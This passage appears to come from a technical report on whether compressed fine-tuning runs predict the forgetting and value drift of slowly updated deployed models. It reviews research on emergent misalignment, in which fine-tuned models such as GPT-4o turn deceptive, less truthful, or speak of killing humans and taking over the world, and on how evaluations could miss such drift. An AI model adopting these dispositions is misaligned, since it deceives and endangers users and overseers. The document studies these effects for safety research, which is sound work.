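The constant E is more directly relevant to compression. It is about 0.05 for every kind of text, so the law predicts some forgetting even when the new data have almost no effect. Bethune and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which had fallen to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning raised it to a thirtieth of the peak. They think this increase cancels some of the benefit of the gradual decrease, and would do so even if the model kept training on its old data. A compressed run also raises the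 rate, often by much more, so part of the damage measured in such a run could come from the increase alone, regardless of what users' conversations contained.

Neither law measures the length of training by cumulative learning rate. For pretraining, Bethune and colleagues cite a law by Tissue and colleagues that accounts for the learning-rate schedule. Fitting a similar law for forgetting would require fine-tuning runs at several learning rates and replacing Kalajdzievski's N with N times the rate. If runs at different rates then fell on one curve, compression between those rates would be harmless, at least for forgetting.

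### Training to the same loss at different rates

Kalajdzievski's linear relationship implies that two models with the same loss on the new data should have forgotten about equally much. Marek and colleagues tested this for the learning rate, and their experiment is the most direct evidence on when compression is harmless. They pretrained language models with 6 million parameters on English text until all had reached a loss of 3.2. Then they fine-tuned the models on Spanish at different learning rates and stopped each run at the same Spanish loss. In this matched-learning design, every run learned the same amount of Spanish, so any difference in English must come from how the model learned it.

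The models trained at lower learning rates forgot less English, so the straight line does not hold when the rate changes. But lowering the rate helped less as the rate fell, and it stopped helping at the low rates where training approached the small-step limit and rate times steps stayed constant. The pattern was the same when a penalty discouraged the model from changing its predictions on English text.

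This implies a threshold for the laboratory's learning rate. If a deployment trains at a very low rate and the laboratory uses a rate thirty times as high but still below the threshold, the two models should have forgotten equally much by the time they have learned equally much. Above the threshold, the laboratory's model forgets more, so a compressed run exaggerates the loss of old abilities.

An approximation by Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, helps to explain the levelling off. After long pretraining, the gradient of the loss on old data is close to zero, so for small changes to the weights

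increase in old loss ≈ ½ × d² × κ,

where d is the distance the weights have moved and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. Some of the movement teaches the model Spanish, and some of it is noise. For a given cumulative learning rate, the variance due to noise is proportional to the learning rate, and so is the forgetting it causes.

Suppose that learning Spanish raises a model's English loss by 0.10 at any learning rate, and that noise adds another 0.20 at the laboratory's rate and shrinks in proportion to the rate. The total increase is 0.30 at the laboratory's rate, 0.20 at half that rate, 0.15 at a quarter, 0.125 at an eighth, and 0.107 at a thirtieth, the rate of the slow process. A laboratory that never lowered its rate would therefore report almost three times the forgetting of the slow process. Noise is only one possible cause of the extra forgetting, since large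 steps along steep directions would also do more damage at high rates.

Researchers cannot apply the threshold found in a model of 6 million parameters to one a thousand times as large, but they can use the same method to find the larger model's threshold. They can halve the learning rate and count the steps needed to reach the same performance on the new task. If 500 steps at a rate of 0.0001 become 1,000 at 0.00005, the product of rate and steps is 0.05 both times, and the higher rate is probably low enough. If they become only 800, the product falls to 0.04, and the higher rate is too high. This test takes two or three runs at neighbouring rates instead of one run thirty times as long.

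The step count is not a sufficient check, because it measures progress on the new task. A steep direction might matter little for Spanish but a great deal for English, so the researcher should also compare forgetting at the two rates. Marek and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so someone studying values would have to compare refusals or flattery too. Their models learned from one fixed body of Spanish, whereas the data in a deployment keep changing.

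### Equal gains, unequal losses

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found much larger effects in models people actually use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ToolUse, a task that involves choosing software tools and filling in their settings. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. One run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 examples, and a more aggressive run used a rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64. The more aggressive run scored 1.03 percentage points higher on ToolUse, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points lower on a set of abilities the model already had.

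Both runs went through the 4,046 training examples twice, which takes about 506 updates in batches of 16 and 126 in batches of 64. The aggressive run is therefore much like a compressed version of the gentle one, with the same data, larger batches, fewer updates and a higher learning rate. Joshi and colleagues report four similar pairs of runs for Llama models, in which the new task was either MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The table shows how the aggressive run's settings differed from the gentle run's, followed by both runs' results in percentage points.

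| Model and new task | Updates | Learning rate | Cumulative rate | Gain on new task, gentle / aggressive | Change in older abilities, gentle / aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ToolUse | ÷ 4 | × 5 | × 1.25 | 25.1 / 26.1 | −1.4 / −10.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | ÷ 8 | × 5 | × 0.63 | 12.1 / 9.3 | +0.6 / −33.0 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | ÷ 4 | × 10 | × 2.5 | 18.2 / 22.6 | −1.6 / −25.9 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | ÷ 8 | × 5 | × 0.63 | 6.2 / 4.3 | −2.7 / −24.0 |
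| Llama 1B, IFEval | ÷ 8 | × 5 | × 0.63 | 24.6 / 26.3 | −3.9 / −20.8 |

The second row gives the strongest evidence. The aggressive run, compressed by a factor of only eight, had a lower cumulative learning rate and learned less, yet it lost 33 points on older abilities, while the gentle run lost nothing. The total amount of training cannot explain this difference, so the cause must be the combination of fewer, larger steps and larger batches.

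These pairs do not show that every compressed run would do so badly. Under the square-root rule for Adam, the learning rate can be twice as high when batches are four times as large, and about 2.8 times as high when they are eight times as large. The aggressive runs used rates five or ten times as high. A lab that followed the rule might avoid much of the damage. But a lab that matched the cumulative learning rate would need rates four or eight times as high for those batch sizes, which is close to the rates in the table.

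Much of the loss was in how the models wrote rather than what they knew. In the aggressive ToolUse run, the IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, but the MMLU score fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%, and MMLU only requires choosing between given answers. Joshi and colleagues saw the same split in a wider set of runs on three tasks. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers and by 3 to 8 points on the others. Two of the tests that required written answers measured how the model handles harmful prompts. If large steps have damaged a model's writing, its score on such a test may change even though its willingness to help with harmful requests has not.

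The wider set of runs is weaker evidence about compression, because the researchers fixed the number of passes through the data at two. At a given batch size, a run with a fifth of the learning rate therefore takes the same number of steps and has a fifth of the cumulative rate. The model moves less and usually learns less, which is partly why it forgets less. The slower run would have needed ten passes to reach the same cumulative rate. The researchers did try three, which brought slightly higher gains with little additional forgetting, but the gains were still smaller than those at higher rates.

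Studies that fix the length of training often find that a low learning rate preserves old abilities but limits learning of the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a baseline with a low learning rate lost only 1.5 points on general benchmarks, while standard fine-tuning lost 9.6. But the baseline reached only 65.8% on the new task, compared with 83.5% for standard fine-tuning. This comparison is useful to a developer with a fixed training budget, but much less useful for judging compression, because a slow deployment compensates for smaller steps with more of them.

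Matched learning is the better design, but a laboratory can use it only if it knows how much the deployed model learns. Cursor, for example, publishes such figures for its coding model. A laboratory could train its own model until it had improved by the same amount, then measure the side effects.

### Distance from the original model

It would save a great deal of testing if one number could show how far a model had departed from its original behaviour. The usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

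KL = average of log(p₀/p₁),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to a piece of text, p₁ is the probability that the tuned model gives to it, and the average is over text that the original model would write. Suppose the original refuses a certain request half the time and the tuned model refuses it a tenth of the time. Counting only the choice between refusing and helping, the divergence is

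0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

If the two models behave identically, it is zero.

Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. When they added a penalty on the KL divergence for that data, forgetting almost disappeared. The divergence is therefore worth controlling, but it is hardly an independent predictor, because on old data it measures nearly the same thing as forgetting. A warning sign that required only the new data would be more useful, and Joshi and colleagues looked for one. They recorded the loss on the new task and how far the weights had moved, using three measures of distance. Neither differed noticeably between runs that forgot severely and runs that did not. In terms of the approximation by Watts and colleagues, the aggressive runs may have moved about as far as the gentle ones, but in directions where the old loss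 curves more steeply.

The KL divergence is also an average, so rare situations barely affect it. This weakness matters more for values than for abilities. If one text in a thousand contains a harmful request, the large change in refusals above adds only about 0.0005 to the average. A compressed run could closely match a deployment's overall divergence and still differ from it on the few requests that a safety researcher cares about.

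In Kalajdzievski's experiments, the training data that most reduced reasoning ability was not the data that most reduced refusals. The model trained on news articles lost more of its reasoning ability than the one trained on OpenOrca. But out of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model only 16. The sample is small, and both fine-tuned models used the smallest LoRA matrices, which caused the least forgetting. OpenOrca probably reduced refusals more because it trains a model to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

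Distance from the original model also matters in a dispute over on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. A model trained on answers it was already fairly likely to give might need to change less than one trained on someone else's. According to Joshi and colleagues, recent papers by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues treat on-policy training as the key to learning without forgetting, and attribute forgetting in SFT to its use of outside examples.

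Joshi and colleagues reply that those comparisons depended heavily on the learning rate. They reran one in which Llama 8B learned MMLU either by SFT or by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and learns from their scores. SFT had caused far more forgetting, but its learning rate was ten times that of GRPO. When they cut the SFT rate to a fifth of its original value and used smaller batches, SFT gained 12.1 points and lost nothing, while GRPO gained 12.0 and lost 1.2.

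On-policy training still had advantages. In the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO gained more on MMLU than the gentler SFT run and lost only 0.1 points, compared with 2.7. The researchers also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns from the predictions of a copy that has seen the example answer. When they chose settings for both gain and retention, self-distillation and SFT were about equal on chemistry questions and ToolUse. On questions from the American bar examination, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but its forgetting still became severe at high enough rates. On-policy training therefore seems to raise the threshold for severe forgetting without removing it. If a laboratory uses SFT on stored answers to imitate a deployment that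 learns on-policy, it may cause severe forgetting at a learning rate that would have been safe on-policy.

### When the large steps come

The damage from a large step also depends on when the model takes it. Prashant and colleagues proved an upper limit on the forgetting caused by one update:

forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L,

where L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof uses the fact that a high loss allows a large gradient, and a large gradient moves the weights further at a given rate.

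When the limit is summed over a whole run, its first term depends on the cumulative learning rate, so thirty steps and one step thirty times as large contribute equally if the loss is the same. The second term depends on η², so the single large step contributes thirty times as much. This agrees with the idea of a threshold below which the second term is too small to matter. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and actual forgetting may be far below it.

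Prashant and colleagues turned the limit into a training method called FINCH, which makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. At a loss of 4 the rate is half of what it would be at a loss of 1, and at a loss of 0.25 it is twice as high, up to a fixed maximum. The model therefore takes small steps while the loss on the new material is high and larger steps as it falls. They tested the method on two models and three tasks: following instructions in Galician, answering chemistry questions, and learning facts about invented authors. Across the six combinations, standard fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by a total of 61.9 points, and FINCH lowered them by 3.9.

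On the invented-authors task, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% with FINCH and 83.5% with standard fine-tuning, so the two runs learned about equally well. Standard fine-tuning lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, while FINCH left it almost unchanged. The order of large and small steps thus strongly affected what the model forgot. A compressed run at a constant high learning rate has the worst order, because its first update is a full-size step on a model that has not adapted at all.

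A laboratory could use a schedule like FINCH to limit the exaggeration. It is less clear that the result would resemble a slow deployment, because Prashant and colleagues did not compare FINCH with a slower run that had learned as much. Although FINCH preserved the models' general abilities, the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy still rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 under standard fine-tuning. A researcher who checked only the general benchmarks would have missed this change.

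### Capacity, sharpness and replay

Some forgetting happens at any step size, because a model can store only so much. Marek and colleagues showed this with two 6-million-parameter models, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. With a KL penalty to protect its English, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little capacity left and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. The problem extends beyond toy models, since developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

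Compressed runs should reproduce forgetting caused by limited capacity fairly well, because it depends on how much the model has to store, not on how many steps that takes. A laboratory can therefore separate it from forgetting caused by large steps by lowering the learning rate while keeping the amount learned the same. Any forgetting that disappears was caused by step size and would not have appeared in a slow deployment. The rest may come from limited capacity or from conflict between the new data and the old, and would probably appear in a slow deployment too.

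Pretraining also affects the threshold. Watts and colleagues pretrained small models with a method that favours flat regions of the loss, where moving the weights does less harm. They fine-tuned the models at rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and compared them at equal loss on the new data. On computer code, the flatter 60-million-parameter model lost 0.1 on its old data, while the ordinary one lost 0.5. In a model with 1 billion parameters, a short extra phase of such training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. A shorter final phase of falling learning rates in pretraining also helped, as did higher learning rates, which Marek and colleagues found too. Two models with equal scores can therefore tolerate very different step sizes, so a researcher should look for the threshold in the deployed model itself.

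Replay has the largest effect. In experiments by Bethune and colleagues, mixing in 1% old text prevented most forgetting and hardly affected learning. In one run with the smallest model, that was only about 600,000 tokens. Marek and colleagues found that a model can generate its own substitute when the old text is unavailable. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and a KL penalty on text the model had generated almost eliminated forgetting. But when they trained the model to predict substitute text from another source, without the KL penalty, it forgot more than it did without replay.

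Replay also let Marek and colleagues raise the learning rate without the usual increase in forgetting. Their small models reached the target loss in Spanish much sooner and retained their ability in English. If a company uses replay in its daily updates, a laboratory can probably compress the process further by using it too.

A compressed run should use as much replay as the deployment does, even if that is none. Adding replay merely to make the large steps safe would be a mistake, because replay trains a model to behave as it did before, including refusing what it used to refuse. If the real deployment has no replay, the laboratory's model may keep old behavior that the deployed model would lose, and the run would then understate drift instead of exaggerating it.

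## Whether values respond to step size as abilities do

Larger steps seem to cause extra forgetting of abilities only when the learning rate is above a threshold. If refusals, honesty and political opinions followed the same rule, a laboratory could find the threshold with language tests that take little compute, then trust its compressed runs on values too. Whether they do depends on how fine-tuning changes values, which researchers disagree about.

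### Erosion or a new disposition

Some researchers think that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training. Pretraining gives a model the ability to write almost anything, including instructions for fraud, and alignment training then adds a tendency to refuse. Later updates overwrite part of that tendency, much as they overwrite knowledge of a language missing from the new data. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), for example, classes emergent misalignment as catastrophic forgetting. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), even harmless fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn a model's internal representations of safety into a refusal, though it leaves the representations themselves in place.

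Other researchers think the model learns a new general disposition. Thousands of examples of insecure code, delivered without a warning, can teach a model to write insecure code. They can also teach it to be an assistant that harms its users, which would produce the same code and other harmful behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this account because models fine-tuned to show a particular character kept their general capabilities while their behaviour changed consistently across many contexts. If fine-tuning had eroded the models, they would probably have lost some of those capabilities.

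If values erode, the results on forgetting should carry over. Large steps would exaggerate the drift, smaller steps would reduce it to some minimum, and almost any training data could cause it. If the model instead learns a new disposition, the content of the data and how thoroughly the model learns it matter more. Step size would then matter mainly if it affected whether the model learns the narrow lesson or the broad one, and it might well do so. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for training to reach than narrow misalignment. Large steps favour flat regions of the loss. If the general solution is also the flatter one, a compressed run would tend to find it, while slow training might settle on the narrow one.

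An experiment in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) counts against the idea that fine-tuning causes misalignment only by eroding safety training. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. OpenAI had still trained it to be a helpful assistant, so the experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning eroded the effects of that training.

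Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning merely strips away alignment by comparing misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from. If it does, both should do badly on the same questions. On 1,414 everyday user questions, the correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged 0.30, so the pretrained model's score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's score.

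The new disposition is probably not a villain character the model could already play, either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that prompting a model to play an evil character produces a different pattern of behaviour than misalignment training does.

### When misalignment appears

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included talk of killing humans and taking over the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, and about 6% were misaligned on 48 questions they chose in advance.

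Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models with two random seeds each, on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which takes 43 updates. For every model trained on insecure code, they trained a control on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", and another AI model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than its control, to exclude any erosion that training on code of either kind would have caused.

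Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one seed. GPT-4o also became misaligned, but its values did not all change together, as the scores below show (in percent, higher is better).

| Test of GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 83.0 | 63.5 |
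| Ethical conduct while pursuing rewards (MACHIAVELLI) | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| The 240 sentences | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Honesty fell by about 20 points while refusals barely moved. The score on a question about ruling the world dropped from 97% to 67%, but the score on "I feel bored" dropped only from 97% to 95%. If the model had simply lost its safety training, it should have started to accept harmful requests. In other experiments, refusals change first. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five updates. A compressed run could therefore reproduce slow drift in refusals correctly but be wrong about honesty or the pursuit of power.

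To find out when misalignment began, Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models during training. They report saving a checkpoint every five updates, although the onsets they list, such as 8, 12 and 24, suggest a spacing of four. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model did not differ significantly from its control. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. One DeepSeek run had learned 93.3% of it by update 8, and misalignment rose steeply from there. Misalignment thus began after the models had learned most of the task, but not always late in the run, since the DeepSeek run still had four fifths of its training left.

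This method tends to place the onset too late, because a difference can be real before it becomes statistically significant. There is some evidence that this happened with Qwen. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen model instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, 43–48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the control. Qwen had apparently changed a good deal before its ordinary answers showed it. DeepSeek had changed much less. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave 45% misaligned answers, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

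Honesty scores on TruthfulQA fell in 13 runs, and they tracked progress on the task much more closely than the scores on the 240 sentences did. In two runs, TruthfulQA scores began falling before the model had learned 6% of the task, around update 3 in one and update 12 in the other.

The timing also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. No model remained safe beyond the fourth update, and by the last safe checkpoint they had completed, on average, only 39% of their reduction in training loss. Reckless medical advice is close to what the 240 sentences measure, so the model has to generalise less. A laboratory running six updates would probably notice the effect of the medical data but could miss the effect of the code.

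### GPT-4o at 3% of the usual rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training partway and test it. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, while its misalignment, measured as the gap between its alignment score and the control's, fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

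The smaller steps probably also moved the weights much less in total, so this result may not show that large steps cause misalignment. The appendix on GPT-4o mentions no extra updates to compensate. If the number of updates stayed the same, the cumulative learning rate also fell to 3% of its usual value. In a run of 43 updates, that equals about 1.3 updates at the default rate. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the lower rate as a way to end training before the late phase in which misalignment develops. They attribute the misalignment to training for too long, and the checkpoints of the open models support this explanation, because stopping early avoided misalignment without any change in the rate.

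Still, the two GPT-4o runs had learned the task almost equally well, so the result shows that a model can learn nearly the whole task with far less misalignment. That is what matters to a developer who can stop training once the task is learned. But a deployed system that updates every day keeps training, and nobody knows whether GPT-4o would have remained aligned if training had continued at the low rate.

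The missing experiment is to train at 0.03 times the default rate for about 33 times as many updates, preferably on fresh examples, to match the fast run's cumulative learning rate. If the misalignment returned in full, total movement would be responsible, and the fast run would be a fair preview of the slow one. Otherwise, step size would be responsible, and the fast run would have overstated the misalignment that slow training produces.

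Schreiber and Goldstein tried something closer to a slow deployment. They split the training data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one piece after another, for instance 100 examples at a time. Small pieces produced no measurable change, while large ones took the model past the transition in one step. They did not pursue the search for a size in between.

Other studies vary the learning rate without matching what the models learn. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the examples in an ordinary instruction dataset that it rated most likely to damage safety. At a rate of 0.00001, the model complied with 13.9% of harmful requests, far fewer than at higher rates, but it may also have learned less from the instructions. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) covers a much wider range, from 0.0002 down to 0.0000002, and finds little variation in harmful compliance. But those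 runs used a defence designed to prevent this kind of damage, so they can't show the effect of the learning rate alone.

No published study seems to have compared refusals, honesty or stated values across a wide range of learning rates while holding the amount learned constant. Marek and colleagues' experiment teaching models Spanish has no counterpart for values. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) noted that research on safety damage had generally not explored the learning rate or the optimizer. The effect of training longer was also unclear. One group had found slightly less harmful behaviour after five passes through the data than after one, while another had found that harm generally increased with each pass.

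### Two opposite errors

A compressed run can raise a false alarm. Its large steps may give a model a general disposition that many small steps would not, or weaken its refusals through noise and overshooting that would not occur in the slow process. A laboratory that sees its model turn deceptive after six updates might then block a deployment that would have been safe.

The same run can also give false reassurance if it stops too soon. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs were still safe at update 8. A laboratory that stopped after six updates of that size would have found a model that wrote insecure code very well and showed no significant sign of broader misalignment. A company that continued the training for months might have found that broader misalignment did appear.

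*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that would have looked more effective than it was if tested for only one pass through the training data. The defence, which blocks certain internal features associated with misalignment, worked for the first pass, but misalignment returned when training continued for several more. The longer runs used a constant learning rate, set at half the original starting value, instead of one that fell steadily to zero. Both schedules give the same cumulative learning rate over the first pass, so a higher cumulative rate during that pass does not explain why misalignment returned.

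Lowering the learning rate makes a false alarm less likely, but unless the laboratory also adds updates, it reduces the run's cumulative learning rate and makes false reassurance more likely. Keeping the rate high and adding updates makes false reassurance less likely but a false alarm more likely. Either error could explain the GPT-4o result, because the default run may have exaggerated the danger or the gentler run may have ended before the danger appeared.

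Matching the cumulative learning rate would prevent false reassurance if the onset depended on that quantity alone, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it does. The onset might instead depend on how far the training loss has fallen, or on how many separate updates the model has had in which to move from the narrow lesson to the broad one. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the checkpoints, because each model was trained at only one learning rate.

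### Different routes to the same loss

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a matched-learning test. They tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could teach a model the same narrow data with less broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice for about 300 updates, letting the rate fall smoothly, restart from its peak, or cycle up and down. Then they searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in score within such a pair would mean that alignment depended on the schedule and not only on how well the model had learned the data.

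With only 24 test questions, some differences reached 19 points on a 100-point scale, mostly by chance. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was about 1.5 to 4 points, depending on the test. Training loss predicted misalignment much better than the schedule did. This is evidence that a laboratory could not easily create or avoid misalignment just by changing its step size.

It is fairly weak evidence, because the schedules' peak learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00003, differed only threefold. That is small compared with the thirtyfold compression in the running example, or with the cut that Schreiber and Goldstein made for GPT-4o. Both rates might lie below the threshold, in which case their results should agree, or both might lie above it. The financial advice, like the medical advice, is also harmful in itself, so the narrow lesson and the broad one may be hard to separate however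 the model is trained.

The same experiments may also explain the late onset. In most of the model and data combinations Zhang and colleagues tried, misalignment rose linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would count as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.05, although the second would hardly change a score on the task. A model could therefore seem to have finished learning while its values were still changing steadily. If so, a compressed run should match the deployment's training loss as well as its task score, because two models can have the same score even when their losses differ by several halvings.

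### Sudden or merely steep

Several studies describe alignment as failing suddenly. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch, who divided emergent misalignment into phases and found that alignment deteriorates last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. Springer and colleagues cite other studies in which models stayed stable for several updates and then failed quickly. If alignment does fail suddenly, a compressed run that ended just before the failure would give no warning of it.

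Springer and colleagues argue that such failures may be smooth. They assume that alignment depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply, and that the new task at first pushes the weights in other directions. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After a cumulative learning rate of t, it has turned toward the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to t, so the weights have moved along them by an amount proportional to t². The damage is proportional to the square of that distance, which gives

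damage ∝ λ × γ² × t⁴,

where λ is the curvature of the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path toward them.

A quantity that grows with the fourth power of t stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. It reaches one ten-thousandth of its final value a tenth of the way through a run, and one sixteenth at the halfway point. This growth also magnifies small errors in matching a deployment. If a laboratory's cumulative learning rate is 20% too high, the damage roughly doubles. If the new task pushes directly on the sensitive directions from the start, as harmful data might, the damage grows with t² instead, and the same error increases it by only 44%.

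The law describes gradient flow, so a compressed run with small enough steps and the right t should reproduce the onset. But gradient noise along the sensitive directions causes damage proportional to t times the learning rate, which for small t is larger than anything proportional to t⁴. A compressed run with too much noise could therefore erode refusals from the first update, when a slow run would show almost no erosion for months.

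The proof sets a lower limit on the damage early in training, and it assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned. Springer and colleagues confirmed on two small models that a few directions account for most of the curvature. They also found that the overlap between a model's weight changes and those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones, though not when they trained with LoRA. They did not test whether damage grew with the fourth power of t. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA throughout, so their late onsets don't test the law either.

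### How quickly training sets a model's opinions

Emergent misalignment is an extreme change, but most users of a deployed assistant would never notice a drift of that kind in ordinary conversation. They might notice if the assistant began to take sides on immigration. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured these more ordinary changes. The researchers adapted prompts from people in 75 countries into 550 questions on 11 subjects, including abortion, climate change and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral.

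They recorded the size of each change and how soon it came. Drift magnitude is how much the average probability of a stance changes from the start to the end of a training stage. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Bhatia and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models from their pretrained base versions. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the data. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive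 answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions.

The WildChat change had a drift time of 0.09. The stage lasted about 6,000 updates, and Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500, so the change was nearly complete at about the first checkpoint. It may have happened much faster. The learning rate was highest near the start, so the first 9% of the updates account for about 15% of the cumulative learning rate. Because drift time counts updates, it makes the change look somewhat more sudden than it was.

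The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is preferred. Bhatia and colleagues used three methods and report little or no drift. That description is accurate for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

Step size could partly explain why preference training moved the models less than supervised fine-tuning did, but it cannot be the whole explanation. PPO and SimPO used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a fortieth of the supervised rate. DPO used 0.00001, half the supervised rate, but raised support for climate action by only 0.01. A method with a twentieth of DPO's learning rate moved the model further on this question.

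Bhatia and colleagues argue that the standard datasets do little to shift a model's position because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises departures from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. A laboratory that imitates a deployment therefore has to copy the training method and the contrast in the feedback as well as the learning rate.

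These runs probably took hours, or at most days. How they compare with months of deployment depends on how much training happens in those months. In the running example, 180 daily updates at a rate of 0.000001 add up to only 0.3% of the cumulative learning rate of the WildChat stage. At one update a day, the deployment would take about 25 years to reach the point where the Llama model had become neutral on immigration. At a hundred such updates a day, it would take three months. If cumulative learning rate governs opinions, a model trained heavily on its users' conversations could go through this whole change in its first three months of deployment and have stable opinions afterwards.

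Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" for changes during initial alignment, when a model that has never been an assistant acquires its first opinions. A deployed model already has opinions, which later training has to replace, and converting training time into deployment time cannot correct for this difference. Their preference stage starts from a more suitable model, but its feedback comes from a fixed set of preference data. DPO and SimPO learn directly from stored pairs of answers, while PPO trains on the model's own answers, scored by a reward model trained on the same pairs. To learn about drift after release, a laboratory would have to start from the released model, use the company's own training method, and save checkpoints much more often than every 500 updates.

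## Order, spacing and interleaving of the data

A laboratory that starts from the released model and copies the company's training method still has to choose the order of the data. When the laboratory in the running example pools 180 days of conversations into six monthly batches, it loses the order of the days within each month. This does no harm if only the total data matters, but if training is path dependent, meaning that the order also affects the end state, the pooled run can end in a different state from the long deployment.

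### Swapping two updates

Take one update on data A and one on data B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the starting weights w, and H_A and H_B the two Hessians there. The update on A moves the weights to w − ηg_A. At that point the gradient of B has changed, and to first approximation it is g_B − ηH_B g_A. Subtracting η times this new gradient gives

A then B: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

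The opposite order gives the same expression with η²H_A g_B at the end, so the two results differ by

η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this formula shrinks with η³ if η is small and the Hessians of both losses change gradually. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the formula on small image classifiers. At learning rates up to 0.01, the measured difference was 99% to 100% of the predicted one.

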